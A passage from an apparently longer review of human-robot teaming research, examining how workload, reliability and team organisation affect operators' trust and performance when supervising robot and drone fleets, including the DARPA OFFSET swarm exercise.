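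Handing tasks to the automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point for every extra 10 per cent of the time that it was on, but did not make them feel less busy. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working reliably. If so, the time they spent checking cancelled out the time they saved. Distrust could keep workload high in this way, but the experiment did not test whether the aviators who trusted the automation least checked it most.

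Reliability did not significantly affect how much the aviators used the automation either. They may not have had time to notice the difference in a five-minute trial. People need about 20 interactions with a robot to adjust their trust to its reliability, according to research cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), and the trial may not have provided that many. In another flight simulation, *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), more reliable automation made people worse at monitoring, while their trust in it, as measured by questionnaires, appeared to have little effect.

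### A correlation from one robot arm

One recent study with a real robot does report a clear negative link between load and trust. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Bristol operated a robot arm in Genoa that swabbed a surface, as a robot might in a nuclear plant. Each person used a joystick, a touchscreen on which the arm followed their finger, and an autonomous mode started with one click. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 in the autonomous mode. The correlation between load and trust was −0.49, so differences in load could account for about a quarter of the variation in trust.

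This result doesn't show that workload lowered trust, because the researchers never changed workload by itself. With the joystick, participants had a harder job, but they also had different controls. In the autonomous mode, they had almost nothing to do, but they also watched the robot carry out the whole task alone. The different controls or the sight of the robot working alone could affect trust regardless of workload.

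García Cárdenas and colleagues describe the correlation as "within conditions". If that means they compared people using the same controls, differences between the controls cannot explain it, though differences between people still can. For example, someone clumsy with a joystick will probably find the task harder and do it worse, and may think less of the robot as a result.

A more basic problem is that some of the correlation between the load and trust scores may come from how the researchers calculated them. Software estimated trust from participants' task performance and bodily signals, not from their own ratings. The load score also came from bodily signals, namely skin conductance, blinking and facial temperature. A person who was tense and performing badly could therefore get a high load score and a low trust score whatever they thought of the robot.

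The averages for the three types of control do not support a simple link between workload and trust either. If workload determined trust, the joystick would have had the lowest trust because it was the most demanding, but its estimated trust was slightly higher than the touchscreen's. The researchers suggest that people were still getting used to the touchscreen. They also write that the autonomous mode produced the highest trust, but in their main estimates it was only 0.04 points above the touchscreen, while the joystick was 0.06 points above it.

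### A simulated team with twice the tasks

Kalluri's study is an agent-based simulation with no human participants. The software represents each person and robot separately and repeatedly applies the same rules to them. Five simulated people and five simulated robots share tasks for about 33 simulated hours. Each person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which goes up when they see a robot succeed and down when they see one fail. Work adds to their stress, which makes them perform worse.

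Kalluri ran five scenarios 50 times each. In the high-workload scenario, trust ended slightly higher than in the baseline. That scenario also had the smallest calibration error, which is the gap between trust and what the robots could do. Kalluri concludes that a higher workload need not damage trust if the robots stay reliable, and that sustained interaction may help people judge them more accurately.

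| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 50 | 58.62 | 11.45 |
| High workload | 70 | 50 | 61.36 | 8.93 |
| "Optimal" settings, experienced people | 82 | 50 | 62.60 | 19.54 |
| Reliable robots, wary people | 90 | 20 | 38.20 | 52.05 |
| Unreliable robots, trusting people | 40 | 70 | 73.23 | 33.20 |

Calibration improved because trust rose, not because the simulated people became better at telling reliable robots from unreliable ones. In every scenario, the calibration error is within 0.3 points of the difference between the robots' reliability and the final trust score. Reliability was 70 in both the baseline and the high-workload scenario, and trust was below 70 in both, so any small increase in trust would also have improved calibration.

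The rise in trust may be unrelated to workload. The high-workload scenario began with 60 tasks instead of 30, but it also raised the share of tasks that people and robots did together from 40 to 80 per cent and cut the robots' autonomy from 70 to 30 per cent. Kalluri's separate tests changed eight factors one at a time, but not the number of tasks. In those tests, more collaboration raised trust, and did so more strongly than in the human experiments used to check the model. The extra tasks also did not make the team busier by the simulation's measure, since people and robots were occupied more than 99 per cent of the time in both scenarios.

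The 2.7-point difference is also small. If the reported standard deviations of 8 to 9 points describe variation between runs, chance alone could plausibly produce it.

In this simulation, people revise their trust according to the outcomes they see, and workload can affect trust only indirectly, for instance by causing stress that spoils some of those outcomes. No rule makes a frustrated person blame the robots or a busy person form a poor impression of them. Adding such a rule could make high workload lower trust, but that result would be no better as evidence about people, because a simulation can show only what follows from its rules.

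In the other scenarios, robots that were 40 per cent reliable ended up with far more trust than robots that were 90 per cent reliable. Kalluri interprets this as a warning about overtrust, but trust also started at 70 for the less reliable robots and 20 for the more reliable ones, and much of that difference remained after 33 simulated hours. The simulation cannot show whether real people would hold on to a first impression for that long.

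### Reliability compared with load

To check the model, Kalluri used a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and others, which combined many experiments on trust in robots. Trust had a correlation of 0.60 with robot performance and 0.17 with features of the task, which include workload among other things. Squaring these correlations shows that robot performance accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in trust, and task features for about 3 per cent.

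The gap is large, but it depends partly on what experimenters chose to vary. Comparing a robot that nearly always works with one that fails half the time will produce a strong correlation, while making a tracking task so slightly harder that people barely notice will produce a weak one. A fairer experiment would vary both reliability and workload by amounts that occur in real missions. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) used a design of this kind in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. They had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable, under both high and low workload. However, they aimed to study performance and where people looked, not trust.

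A team of robots gives an operator less obvious evidence of its reliability than a warning light does. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a ring of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Each participant could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. They could also earn extra points by doing subtractions in a chat window. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 per cent, and if they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them.

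The researchers then modelled how trust changed from one moment to the next:

new trust = a × old trust + b × recent performance + c.

Recent performance was high when the robots had been finding survivors quickly compared with earlier in the search. The model used different values of a, b and c when the search was going well and when it was going badly, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it. For all participants together, b was 13.6 when the search was going badly and 11.1 when it was going well, so trust responded about a fifth more strongly to bad spells. The value of a was close to 1, which means that people adjusted their trust slowly.

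People differed a good deal, and Williams and colleagues sorted them into an "ambivalent" group (59 per cent), a "pessimistic" group that lost trust quickly and regained it slowly (33 per cent) and an "optimistic" group that lost trust slowly and regained it quickly (8 per cent). In the pessimistic group, b was slightly negative, so the model predicted a little less trust when the search was going better. Trust in this group therefore did not follow the robots' performance in the expected way, at least as the researchers measured it.

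That may be because finding survivors is an imperfect sign of how well the robots work. A slow spell could mean that the robots were missing people, that nobody was there, or that the supervisor had set the ring too wide. The robots did not break down, and the researchers did not vary the workload, so the experiment cannot show whether breakdowns or workload matters more. It does show that researchers need different models for different people, even when they predict trust from performance alone.

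With a fleet, unlike a single aid, operators can judge reliability by how often each drone fails or by how many failures they see in total. In the mixed-reality experiment, each drone had the same chance of losing its satellite position regardless of fleet size, so a pilot with fifteen drones faced about three times as many failures as a pilot with five. An operator who goes by each drone's failure rate should trust both fleets equally, but one who goes by the number of recent alarms would trust the larger fleet less, although its drones are just as reliable. Increasing the size of a fleet could therefore lower trust even if workload had no effect, and an experimenter would need to record the failures each operator saw to tell the two explanations apart.

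### Where each prediction holds

The view that reliability affects trust most has the broadest support. It should hold best when operators can see what the robots achieve and have time to learn from it. A drone that keeps returning with clear pictures gives even a busy operator good evidence of its reliability. If a drone reports only that it has found nothing, the operator cannot easily tell whether it searched well, so other factors can influence trust more.

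Workload is most likely to lower trust when another task continuously competes for attention with an aid that often makes mistakes. Workload lowered trust in Karpinsky's experiment and among the people in the 2022 experiment who gave their tasks equal priority. Both experiments used the same kind of warning system with the same reliability, and its false alarms created extra work. An operator who has to clear a drone's false alarms while replanning a search may lose trust in the same way. There is much less reason to expect this when drones rarely need help.

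Busy operators will probably rely more on automation when it can take over work they are struggling to do. The aviators followed more prompts when they felt busy, and the drone pilots left larger fleets alone because they had no attention to spare. Neither group needed to trust the automation more to do this. The only evidence that trust itself rises with workload comes from people who faced a penalty for doing badly, and that evidence is weak.

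Distrust is most likely to add to workload when operators can check the robots as often as they like and each check takes time. Prompts and automatic reports might make checking quicker, but an operator who doubts the robots may also doubt their reports. Researchers could test whether distrust adds to workload in a fleet by making some drones less reliable, keeping the number of required tasks the same, and measuring how much time the operator spends on extra checks.

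## Experiments with several operators sharing responsibility

When two people supervise a fleet together, each depends on the other as well as on the robots. Both may answer the same alarm because one doubts that the other will, which wastes effort, or neither may answer because each is sure the other will. How often either happens depends partly on how they divide the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

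Suppose two operators supervise twelve drones searching a park. The simplest division gives each operator six drones. Each then knows which drones to watch, and if a casualty under drone 3 goes unnoticed, the operator assigned to drone 3 is responsible. But if most casualties lie on one side of the park, one operator struggles to keep up while the other waits.

The operators can instead take fixed roles, with one steering all the drones and the other judging all the pictures. Each has a single job to practise, and they seldom give conflicting orders. The load can still be uneven, since a burst of pictures adds work only for the person judging them, who has nothing to do until the drones reach somewhere useful.

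In a shared pool, either operator can attend to any drone. Whoever is free takes the next problem, so no drone has to wait while an operator sits idle. Two people watching the same pictures may also notice more than one person would. But they may both turn to the same drone, give it contradictory orders, or each assume that the other is dealing with it.

Exchange on request is a compromise in which each operator has their own drones but can lend some to the other. Every drone has one supervisor at a time. But the operators have to spend time making and answering requests, and a borrowed drone does no useful work while it flies across the park.

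The earlier queueing example shows roughly how much sharing robots between operators could help. Each robot runs for 100 s on average and then needs 20 s of an operator's time. If two operators have six robots each, a stopped robot waits about 28 s on average for attention, and 8.1 of the twelve robots are working on average. For about 22 per cent of the time, one operator is idle while the other has a robot waiting. If both operators serve all twelve robots, the mean wait falls to about 20 s and the average number of working robots rises to 8.6.

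If agreeing on who takes which robot adds just two seconds to each 20 s job, that gain is lost and the number of working robots falls back to 8.1. Operators who share robots therefore need a quick way to see what each other is doing.

Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, call the help that teammates give each other backup behaviour, such as taking over an overloaded teammate's task or correcting a mistake. They cite research in which backup helped teams with one heavily loaded member but could do harm when the load was even, because the helpers neglected their own tasks. Sharing a pool of robots makes it easy for operators to back each other up, even when the team doesn't need it.

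### Shared pools and fixed shares

Researchers in Pittsburgh had pairs of operators search for victims with 24 simulated ground robots, either controlling twelve each or sharing all 24. In the first comparison, reported in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), operators set the robots' waypoints by hand. Pairs who divided the robots searched a marginally larger area than pairs who shared them, but did not find more victims.

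The group then added a path planner, so that some pairs no longer had to steer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Teams for Teams*, call the effects of team organisation in this experiment "equivocal". Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, report what appears to be the same four-way comparison. According to Gao and colleagues, the 2011 paper found no significant difference in performance and a slightly lower workload in the shared pools. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* cites *Teams for Teams* as showing that pairs perform worse with a shared pool because they risk giving the same robot conflicting goals, but "equivocal" effects don't support so firm a conclusion.

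Two operators who are given a shared pool of robots may still divide it between them. Wang and colleagues looked at how their 30 pairs, each with a shared pool of 24 robots, organised themselves. Some pairs used joint control, in which both operators looked after all the robots, others split the robots between them, and the rest used a mixture. With the planner, eight pairs chose joint control, four a mixture and three a split. Without it, three chose joint control, three a mixture and nine a split. Pairs who had to steer by hand apparently found it easier to divide the robots and keep out of each other's way.

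Pairs with joint control found more victims than pairs who split the robots, and marked them more accurately. But eight of the eleven joint pairs had the planner, compared with three of the twelve split pairs, so the planner may explain the difference. When the analysis accounted for the planner, organisation still affected the number of victims found per area searched (p = 0.042). The pairs also chose their own strategy, so better pairs may have been more willing to work jointly.

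The joint pairs also missed more of the victims who appeared on camera, even though a second operator might be expected to notice what the first overlooks. The planner may again be the reason, because it kept the robots moving and brought more victims into view. In the pools, pairs later deleted nearly half of the marks they had placed on the map, compared with about 16 per cent when each operator had their own robots. Some of those deletions may have been useful corrections, but others probably removed duplicate marks for victims both operators had found.

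Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, ran a similar comparison with another 24 pairs, who each did three 25-minute searches with 24 robots. In half of the pairs, each operator had twelve robots and could not see the video from the partner's twelve. In the other half, the partners shared all 24. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or area explored. *Modeling Teamwork* uses the same experiment to build its simulation, so the two papers provide one set of evidence.

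Operators in the pools reported a lower workload (p = 0.042), mainly because they rated effort and frustration lower. This test appears to have counted each person three times, once for each search, which overstates the evidence. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs, the average workload did not differ significantly, but the more heavily loaded partner reported a lower workload in the pools (p = 0.012). Partners in the pools also differed more from each other in how many victims they found.

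Gao and colleagues interpret this as load balancing, in which the better searcher takes on more and spares the weaker one. But the results would look the same if one partner let the other do most of the work, because the partner doing less would report less effort and the two would find very different numbers of victims. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the stronger partner stepped in because the weaker one was overloaded.

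The pairs with a pool spent about three minutes of each session talking. The pairs with fixed shares talked for less than one minute and spent more time driving robots by hand. Among the pairs with a pool, those who talked more made fewer errors in marking victims. Talking seems to have helped, though the talkative pairs may simply have been more careful or more skilled. Twenty of the 24 pairs were strangers, and people who know each other's habits might need to talk less.

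### Fixed roles and mixed roles

In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied teams of three operators. Unknown contacts appeared on a map, and the team had to send a scouting vehicle to identify each one. A rescue vehicle then dropped supplies to friendly contacts, and an armed vehicle destroyed threats. In "functional" teams, each operator controlled all three vehicles of one type. In "divisional" teams, each operator controlled one vehicle of each type and could deal with any contact from start to finish.

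Ten three-person teams tried both a functional and a divisional structure. In some sessions, a new contact appeared every 30 s, and in others, the contacts came in two bursts. Teams did better with the steady stream when they were functional and better with the bursts when they were divisional. A likely reason is that a functional team has only one scout operator to handle a burst of unknown contacts, while all three members of a divisional team can work on it.

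Gao and colleagues also report that functional teams finished significantly faster overall, but their statistics do not support this. With their sample, an F value of 1.48 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23, not the reported value below 0.01. One of the figures may be a misprint. The difference between steady and erratic arrivals has much stronger support.

The logs help explain why divisional teams lost time. On average, they sent more than one vehicle to the same contact about 17 times per session, compared with about 10 times for functional teams. In divisional teams, two operators also tried to work on the same contact at once about three times per session. This never happened in functional teams, because no two operators had the same job.

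One session shows how a team can duplicate some work while neglecting other work. The first operator, Alpha, was using all three of their vehicles, while Bravo was using only one. Charlie sent vehicles to four contacts in turn, found that colleagues had already claimed each one, and asked in the chat who was handling a fifth. By then all three of Charlie's vehicles and two of Bravo's were idle, while another unidentified contact had been waiting with no vehicle on its way. Although everyone was trying to help, nobody had the job of checking which contacts were left.

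Teams that exchanged more chat messages sent vehicles to contacts sooner. But typing also takes time, and the number of messages did not correlate significantly with how fast teams dealt with contacts overall.

Gao and colleagues therefore tested displays that showed some of the information teammates would otherwise have to tell each other. In a second experiment, 24 divisional teams worked with and without two aids. One made a contact's icon small and white once someone had sent a vehicle to it. The other listed the contacts nobody had claimed.

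| | No aid | Icons | List | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a contact | 292 s | 277 s | 262 s | 242 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 49.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Chat messages per session | 13.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

With both aids, teams dealt with contacts about a sixth faster and sent far fewer messages. Workload fell significantly, but only by about four points. The icons greatly reduced duplicated assignments, which suggests that operators mostly duplicated work because they didn't know what colleagues had done. If distrust had been the cause, operators would have kept sending vehicles to contacts even when they could see that a colleague had claimed them.

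However, duplication was probably not the main cause of delay. The list alone hardly reduced duplication, yet teams with the list were faster on average than teams with the icons. Gao and colleagues found that the vehicles travelled for less time when teams had the aids, so operators may also have become better at sending the nearest vehicle.

### When a second person adds little

A second operator can take half the load without doubling the output. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs on a simulated bomb search. Half the single operators and half the pairs had six robots that sniffed for bombs inside buildings. The rest had those six plus eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. Partners saw the same map and could type messages to each other. If they gave a robot different orders, it followed the latest one.

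In 20 minutes with the bomb robots, single operators found an average of 5.0 bombs and pairs found 7.1. Pairs kept an average of 4.4 robots active, compared with 3.5 for single operators. Whetten and colleagues attribute the modest gain in bombs found to task saturation, the point at which more active robots no longer improve performance. There were only five buildings to search, so a sixth robot would have helped little.

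This explanation is plausible but has little direct support. The pairs found about 42 per cent more bombs with about 26 per cent more active robots, so they found more bombs per active robot. With only eight pairs and eight single operators, the difference could also be due to chance. Testing for saturation would require changing the number of buildings while keeping the people and robots the same.

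The limit was more striking in mine clearing. Of the 65 mines, single operators cleared an average of 28 and pairs cleared 30.5. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to buildings, where they were easy to find and blocked the way for the bomb robots. The rest were scattered and less important to clear, so a second operator could add less once the easy mines were gone. Whetten and colleagues call this task diffusion, meaning that a task becomes harder and less relevant the longer people work on it.

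The pairs nevertheless had an easier time. In the search for bombs and mines, each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, which suggests they had attention to spare. Their ratings of time pressure were 27 per cent lower. Three-quarters of the people working alone felt they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful, while 69 per cent of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better. The pairs had cleared barely more mines, so these ratings probably reflect how the job felt as well as the results.

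Many pairs divided the roles without instructions. On average, the partner who cleared more mines cleared 26 and the other cleared 4. Whetten and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between this specialisation and the number of mines a pair cleared, but no correlation with the number of bombs found.

The study's measure of specialisation weakens the first result. It is the difference between the numbers of mine-clearing robots that the two partners kept active. If one partner uses hardly any, the difference is nearly the same as the total number in use. A pair with more active mine-clearing robots will then score higher on specialisation and also clear more mines, even if dividing the roles did not help. The sample was also small, since only eight pairs had mines to clear.

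Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to ask what operators might do with their spare capacity. In its basic form, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator attends to it and falls steadily afterwards. If each robot needs a tenth of the operator's time, the fan-out is ten. The simulation defines free capacity as

free capacity = 1 − robots supervised / fan-out,

so an operator with five robots has a free capacity of 50 per cent. Team performance was highest at about that level. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent for the cost of communication.

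The assumptions make such a result almost inevitable. With ten robots, each robot's performance climbs to 0.1 out of a maximum of 1 during its turn, then falls back to zero, so it averages 0.05. A robot that regularly gets more than a tenth of the operator's time gains more in each cycle than it loses, so it keeps improving until it reaches the maximum. Most real robots do not perform twenty times better when someone checks on them more often. Spare time is valuable when extra attention improves what the robots do, but the bomb search shows that operators may have little use for it in some tasks.

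### Exchanging robots

*Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators* (Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß, 2023) tested the exchange of robots between operators on request. Its 52 participants worked in random pairs with 20 simulated robots. Each participant drove a leader robot around an arena, with other robots following, and saw only what was in front of the leader. Each task required between one and twelve robots and earned one point per required robot when completed. Every pair did one ten-minute trial in which the partners could send robots to each other and one in which they could not. In 14 of the 26 pairs, the partners could speak to each other, while in the other 12 they could only send requests through the interface.

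Pairs readily exchanged robots, about 24 in each trial. Exchanging robots did not improve their scores, which averaged 97 points with exchange and 103 without, a difference that was not significant. Robots travelled about 7 per cent less when pairs could exchange them, because the two leaders no longer had to bring their whole teams together for a large task.

Part of the problem was the time spent waiting for borrowed robots to arrive. Another part was specific to this swarm, whose software kept the two teams in contact by stretching a chain of robots between them. Pairs who could exchange robots stayed further apart, so their chains were longer and left fewer robots for the tasks. The best participants chose tasks that suited the number of robots they already had.

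Workload was slightly higher with exchange, at 3.6 compared with 3.3 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.056). Miyauchi and colleagues conclude that designers could add exchange without a significant effect on workload. The data are just as consistent with a small increase, which would be unsurprising because operators also had to make and answer requests. Pairs who could talk scored significantly higher than those who could not, by about 8 per cent.

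Each robot had at most one leader at a time, so the operators could not give it conflicting orders, but the tasks belonged to neither operator. When the operators could not exchange robots, some participants passed over tasks that were too large for their own team if the other team was far away. A task that needed both teams could go undone because each operator had something more convenient to do.

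### Overlapping responsibility and trust

Jayam Patel and Carlo Pinciroli had 14 pairs of people direct eight real robots. They compared fixed roles with an arrangement in which either operator could step in on any part of the job. They also measured trust, whereas the earlier experiments in this section did not report how much the operators trusted the robots or each other.

Pairs reported more trust when their responsibilities could overlap. They also finished sooner, with a median time of 7.93 minutes compared with 10.63 minutes for fixed roles, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real one-quarter reduction in time would matter to a rescue team, but an experiment with 14 pairs can easily miss a difference of that size, so the result neither establishes nor rules out an advantage in speed.

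The workload ratings do not fit a simple rule that trust falls as workload rises. With fixed roles, one of the two operators had too little to do. When roles overlapped, that operator had more work, and both their workload ratings and their trust rose. This fits the idea that an underused operator loses touch with the task, as in the out-of-the-loop problem, and regains some confidence by taking part. The result is weak evidence about overload, because this operator's workload started low.

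However, the operators' controls changed along with their roles, so overlap may not have been what raised trust. Patel and Pinciroli note that detailed control over robots gives people more opportunity to interact and a greater sense of trust, but also more workload and stress. Coarser control reduces workload but can lead to boredom and poorer awareness. The change in controls could therefore have raised both trust and workload even if each operator had kept to a separate part of the job. To isolate the effect of overlap, an experimenter would have to give both operators the same controls throughout and change only their responsibilities.

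*Direct and Indirect Communication* let partners decide how to divide the work and varied how they could communicate. Nine pairs used tablets to direct nine real robots, which had to push six objects to their targets within eight minutes. Each pair did the task four times: without communicating, with speech and gestures, with displays that showed what the partner was doing, and with both.

Ratings of the system's predictability and reliability, and of people's faith in it, were highest with both forms of communication and lowest with neither. Evidence for a difference in overall trust was weaker (p = 0.085). Workload ratings and points scored did not differ significantly. This suggests that trust can change without a measurable change in workload, although a study of 18 people using a four-point workload scale could easily miss a moderate difference.

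Participants understood their partner's intentions best when they could talk, but they gave higher trust ratings with the shared displays than with speech. The questionnaire asked about trust in the system. A display of a robot's status and faults might make the robot seem more reliable, while knowing a partner's intentions may not. Trust between operators and trust in robots can depend on different things, so a researcher who asks only about "the system" may not learn much about how operators trust their partners.

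Pairs also improved as they repeated the task, which added variation to their scores and may have hidden differences between the forms of communication.

### Working in the same room

The clearest drop in trust occurred in an experiment where the operators did not share robots. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, eight pairs worked in a simulated nuclear power station. One person flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find a radiation source, shut it off with a valve, and bring a rescue dummy to safety. The operators depended on each other because only the drone could detect radiation and only the ground robot could turn the valve.

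Each pair did the mission in three ways: together with a shared display of all the cameras, apart with the same display, and together with separate screens that showed each operator only their own robot's camera.

| Average result | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Trust | 5.90 | 4.88 | 5.74 |
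| Mission time | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Awareness of the partner's activity | 5.96 | 5.46 | 3.53 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

Separating the partners raised workload by almost 20 points and lowered trust by about one point. Heart rate, skin conductance and blinking also pointed to a higher workload. Separate screens did not significantly affect workload or trust, but they slowed the pairs, caused more collisions and left each partner less aware of what the other was doing.

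The claim about workload and trust predicts this pattern of a large rise in workload and a significant fall in trust. But the experimenters changed whether the partner was in the same room, which could have affected each rating directly. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface* explains the workload by noting that people in the same room can coordinate through glances and gestures, while people who are apart have to put everything into words. Distance may lower trust for a different reason, such as operators being unable to see whether a silent partner is concentrating or has lost interest.

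The amount of talking cannot fully explain either change. Pairs with separate screens spoke the most, yet their workload and trust were close to those of pairs with the shared display. Performance does not explain the drop in trust either. Pairs with separate screens took longest and had the most collisions, but their trust was almost as high as in their best condition. If operators had based their trust on mission performance, separate screens should have lowered it at least as much as distance did.

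The paper also does not specify whether participants were rating their trust in their partner or in the drones. Both "performance trust" and "moral trust" fell when the partners were apart, and moral trust is more natural to feel towards a colleague than towards a drone. If the ratings concern the partner, they show that distance weakens trust between operators but reveal little about trust in robots.

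The 16 participants were students with no special training in this work, and a crew with years of practice together might cope better at a distance. The experiment also lacked a fourth condition in which partners were apart and had separate screens, as people at two control stations might well be. Distance and separate screens could do more harm together than their individual effects suggest.

### Who answers for a missed event

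When each operator has a fixed share of the robots, it is easy to tell who missed a victim, because only one operator could have seen them. Gao and colleagues suggest that people with fixed shares of the 24 robots reported more workload because they felt pressure, knowing that nobody else would catch a victim they overlooked. Their higher ratings for frustration and effort are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not ask about pressure or responsibility.

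When two operators share a pool of robots, either can act, and each may have good reason to expect the other to do so. Miyauchi and colleagues call this risk "diffusion of responsibility". Two people watching the same robots should miss less if they watch independently, but more if each relaxes because the other is there. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in missed victims between pools and fixed shares, so either both effects were small or they roughly cancelled out.

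The records don't show why a pair missed a victim, because they count misses for the pair rather than for each operator. The software recorded when a victim appeared in a robot's camera and whether anyone marked them, but not whether either operator had looked at that picture, or whether one had seen the victim and left them to the partner. Better alerts would help if nobody looked, while a rule about who acts would help if both looked and neither responded.

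Several of the experiments measure only the division of work. Whetten and colleagues recorded how many robots each person used and how many bombs and mines they found. Miyauchi and colleagues recorded points, distances and exchanges. Those figures can show whether a pair worked efficiently, but a pair can score well and still ignore a rare event because each person leaves it to the other. The nuclear mission gave each person a separate robot, so its results on trust concern people who depend on each other, not people who are jointly responsible for the same alarm.

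The displays for divisional teams come closest to addressing the problem. They showed which contacts had a vehicle on the way, and they greatly reduced duplicated work. But they did not significantly shorten the time that contacts waited for someone to send a vehicle. Participants found the list of contacts useful for checking whether the team had forgotten one, although it did not assign the forgotten contact to anyone.

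## Field exercises and working fleets

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated robots and sessions of under half an hour. In November 2021, two people took turns commanding a swarm of around a hundred drones and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in shifts of up to three and a half hours. This was the last of six field exercises in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) estimated the commanders' workload in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

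### Commanding groups of robots

The swarm had to explore the town, gather intelligence, and find and secure an important target. The robots' cameras read printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot over a radio link, and the robot then had to abandon its task until a medic revived it.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. They issued "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building, instead of steering robots. They could assign a tactic to individual robots or a labelled group, or let software pick nearby robots with the right equipment. Each robot then planned its own route, and a drone with a low battery could swap places with a charged one.

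Missions usually started from a prepared plan in which one signal could start several tactics. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. As with other whole-group commands, the commander's effort hardly depends on the number of robots if they can carry out the play without help.

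The commander also had a good deal of human support, which the ratio of one person to a hundred robots excludes. Safety spotters watched the robots, other people changed batteries and ran the dispatching software, and someone walked through the launch area to revive drones. Another team member decided which plans and tactics the commander should issue.

### Estimating the commanders' workload

Adams and colleagues divided workload into five components: cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded sound. Neural networks used these signals to estimate all the components except visual. For example, they estimated cognitive workload from heart rate, heart-rate variability and changes in noise. The researchers had trained the networks on data from an earlier experiment in which people supervised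 a simulated aircraft.

Every five seconds, the software combined the components with equal weight and scaled the result:

overall workload = 100 × (measured components + values for missing components) / 70.4.

The highest workload total in a model of the aircraft task was 70.4. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The visual component was always missing, because the headset had no eye tracker and could not be worn with one. The researchers filled it in with an average from the aircraft model, so the score could not rise when the display became crowded, even though one commander considered vision the largest part of the workload. The noise meter also kept failing. In the five shifts with any valid readings, only 22 per cent of the readings were usable, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values based on the valid ones.

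The software produced 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours over twelve shifts. It classed 377 of them (3.1 per cent) as overload, or about 31 minutes in total. The paper's figure of 3.2 per cent seems to come from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and underload in none. These percentages include time when the commander was waiting for the team to fix or restart equipment, so they are a poor measure of how often overload occurs during continuous work.

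### What was happening during overload

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots available | Estimates classed as overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 11th, 16:30 | 26 simulated | 0 of 401 |
| 14th, 08:00 | about 90 real, plus simulated | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 12:00 | 30 to 125 at different times | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
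| 18th, 13:30, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 (one commander measured) |

The highest rate of overload occurred with the smallest swarm, on a rainy day when the team worked with simulated robots in a hotel conference room. The longest shift, on the 14th, had very little overload. The missions, commanders and technical faults also varied, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of swarm size. They do show that large swarms did not always lead to frequent overload.

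On the 16th, visiting officials watched for the first 35 minutes, and the commander tried to keep as many robots as possible busy. During that time, 16 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. The figure fell to 5 per cent after the visitors left, even though the team added 30 simulated robots.

During that shift, finding out what the robots were doing seems to have been harder than sending them out. The highest score, 70, came while the commander was working out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks. The longest overload of the day lasted just over three and a half minutes, while the commander was trying to find out which robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

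The longest overload in the data came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes. The mobile network kept failing, the team had just restarted the software with 30 simulated robots, and the commander was trying to issue tactics while the system still wasn't working properly. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated robots at work and mostly stayed in the normal range. Later in that shift, real drones began falling in strong winds while the display was receiving no data from them, and the commander could not call them back for several minutes.

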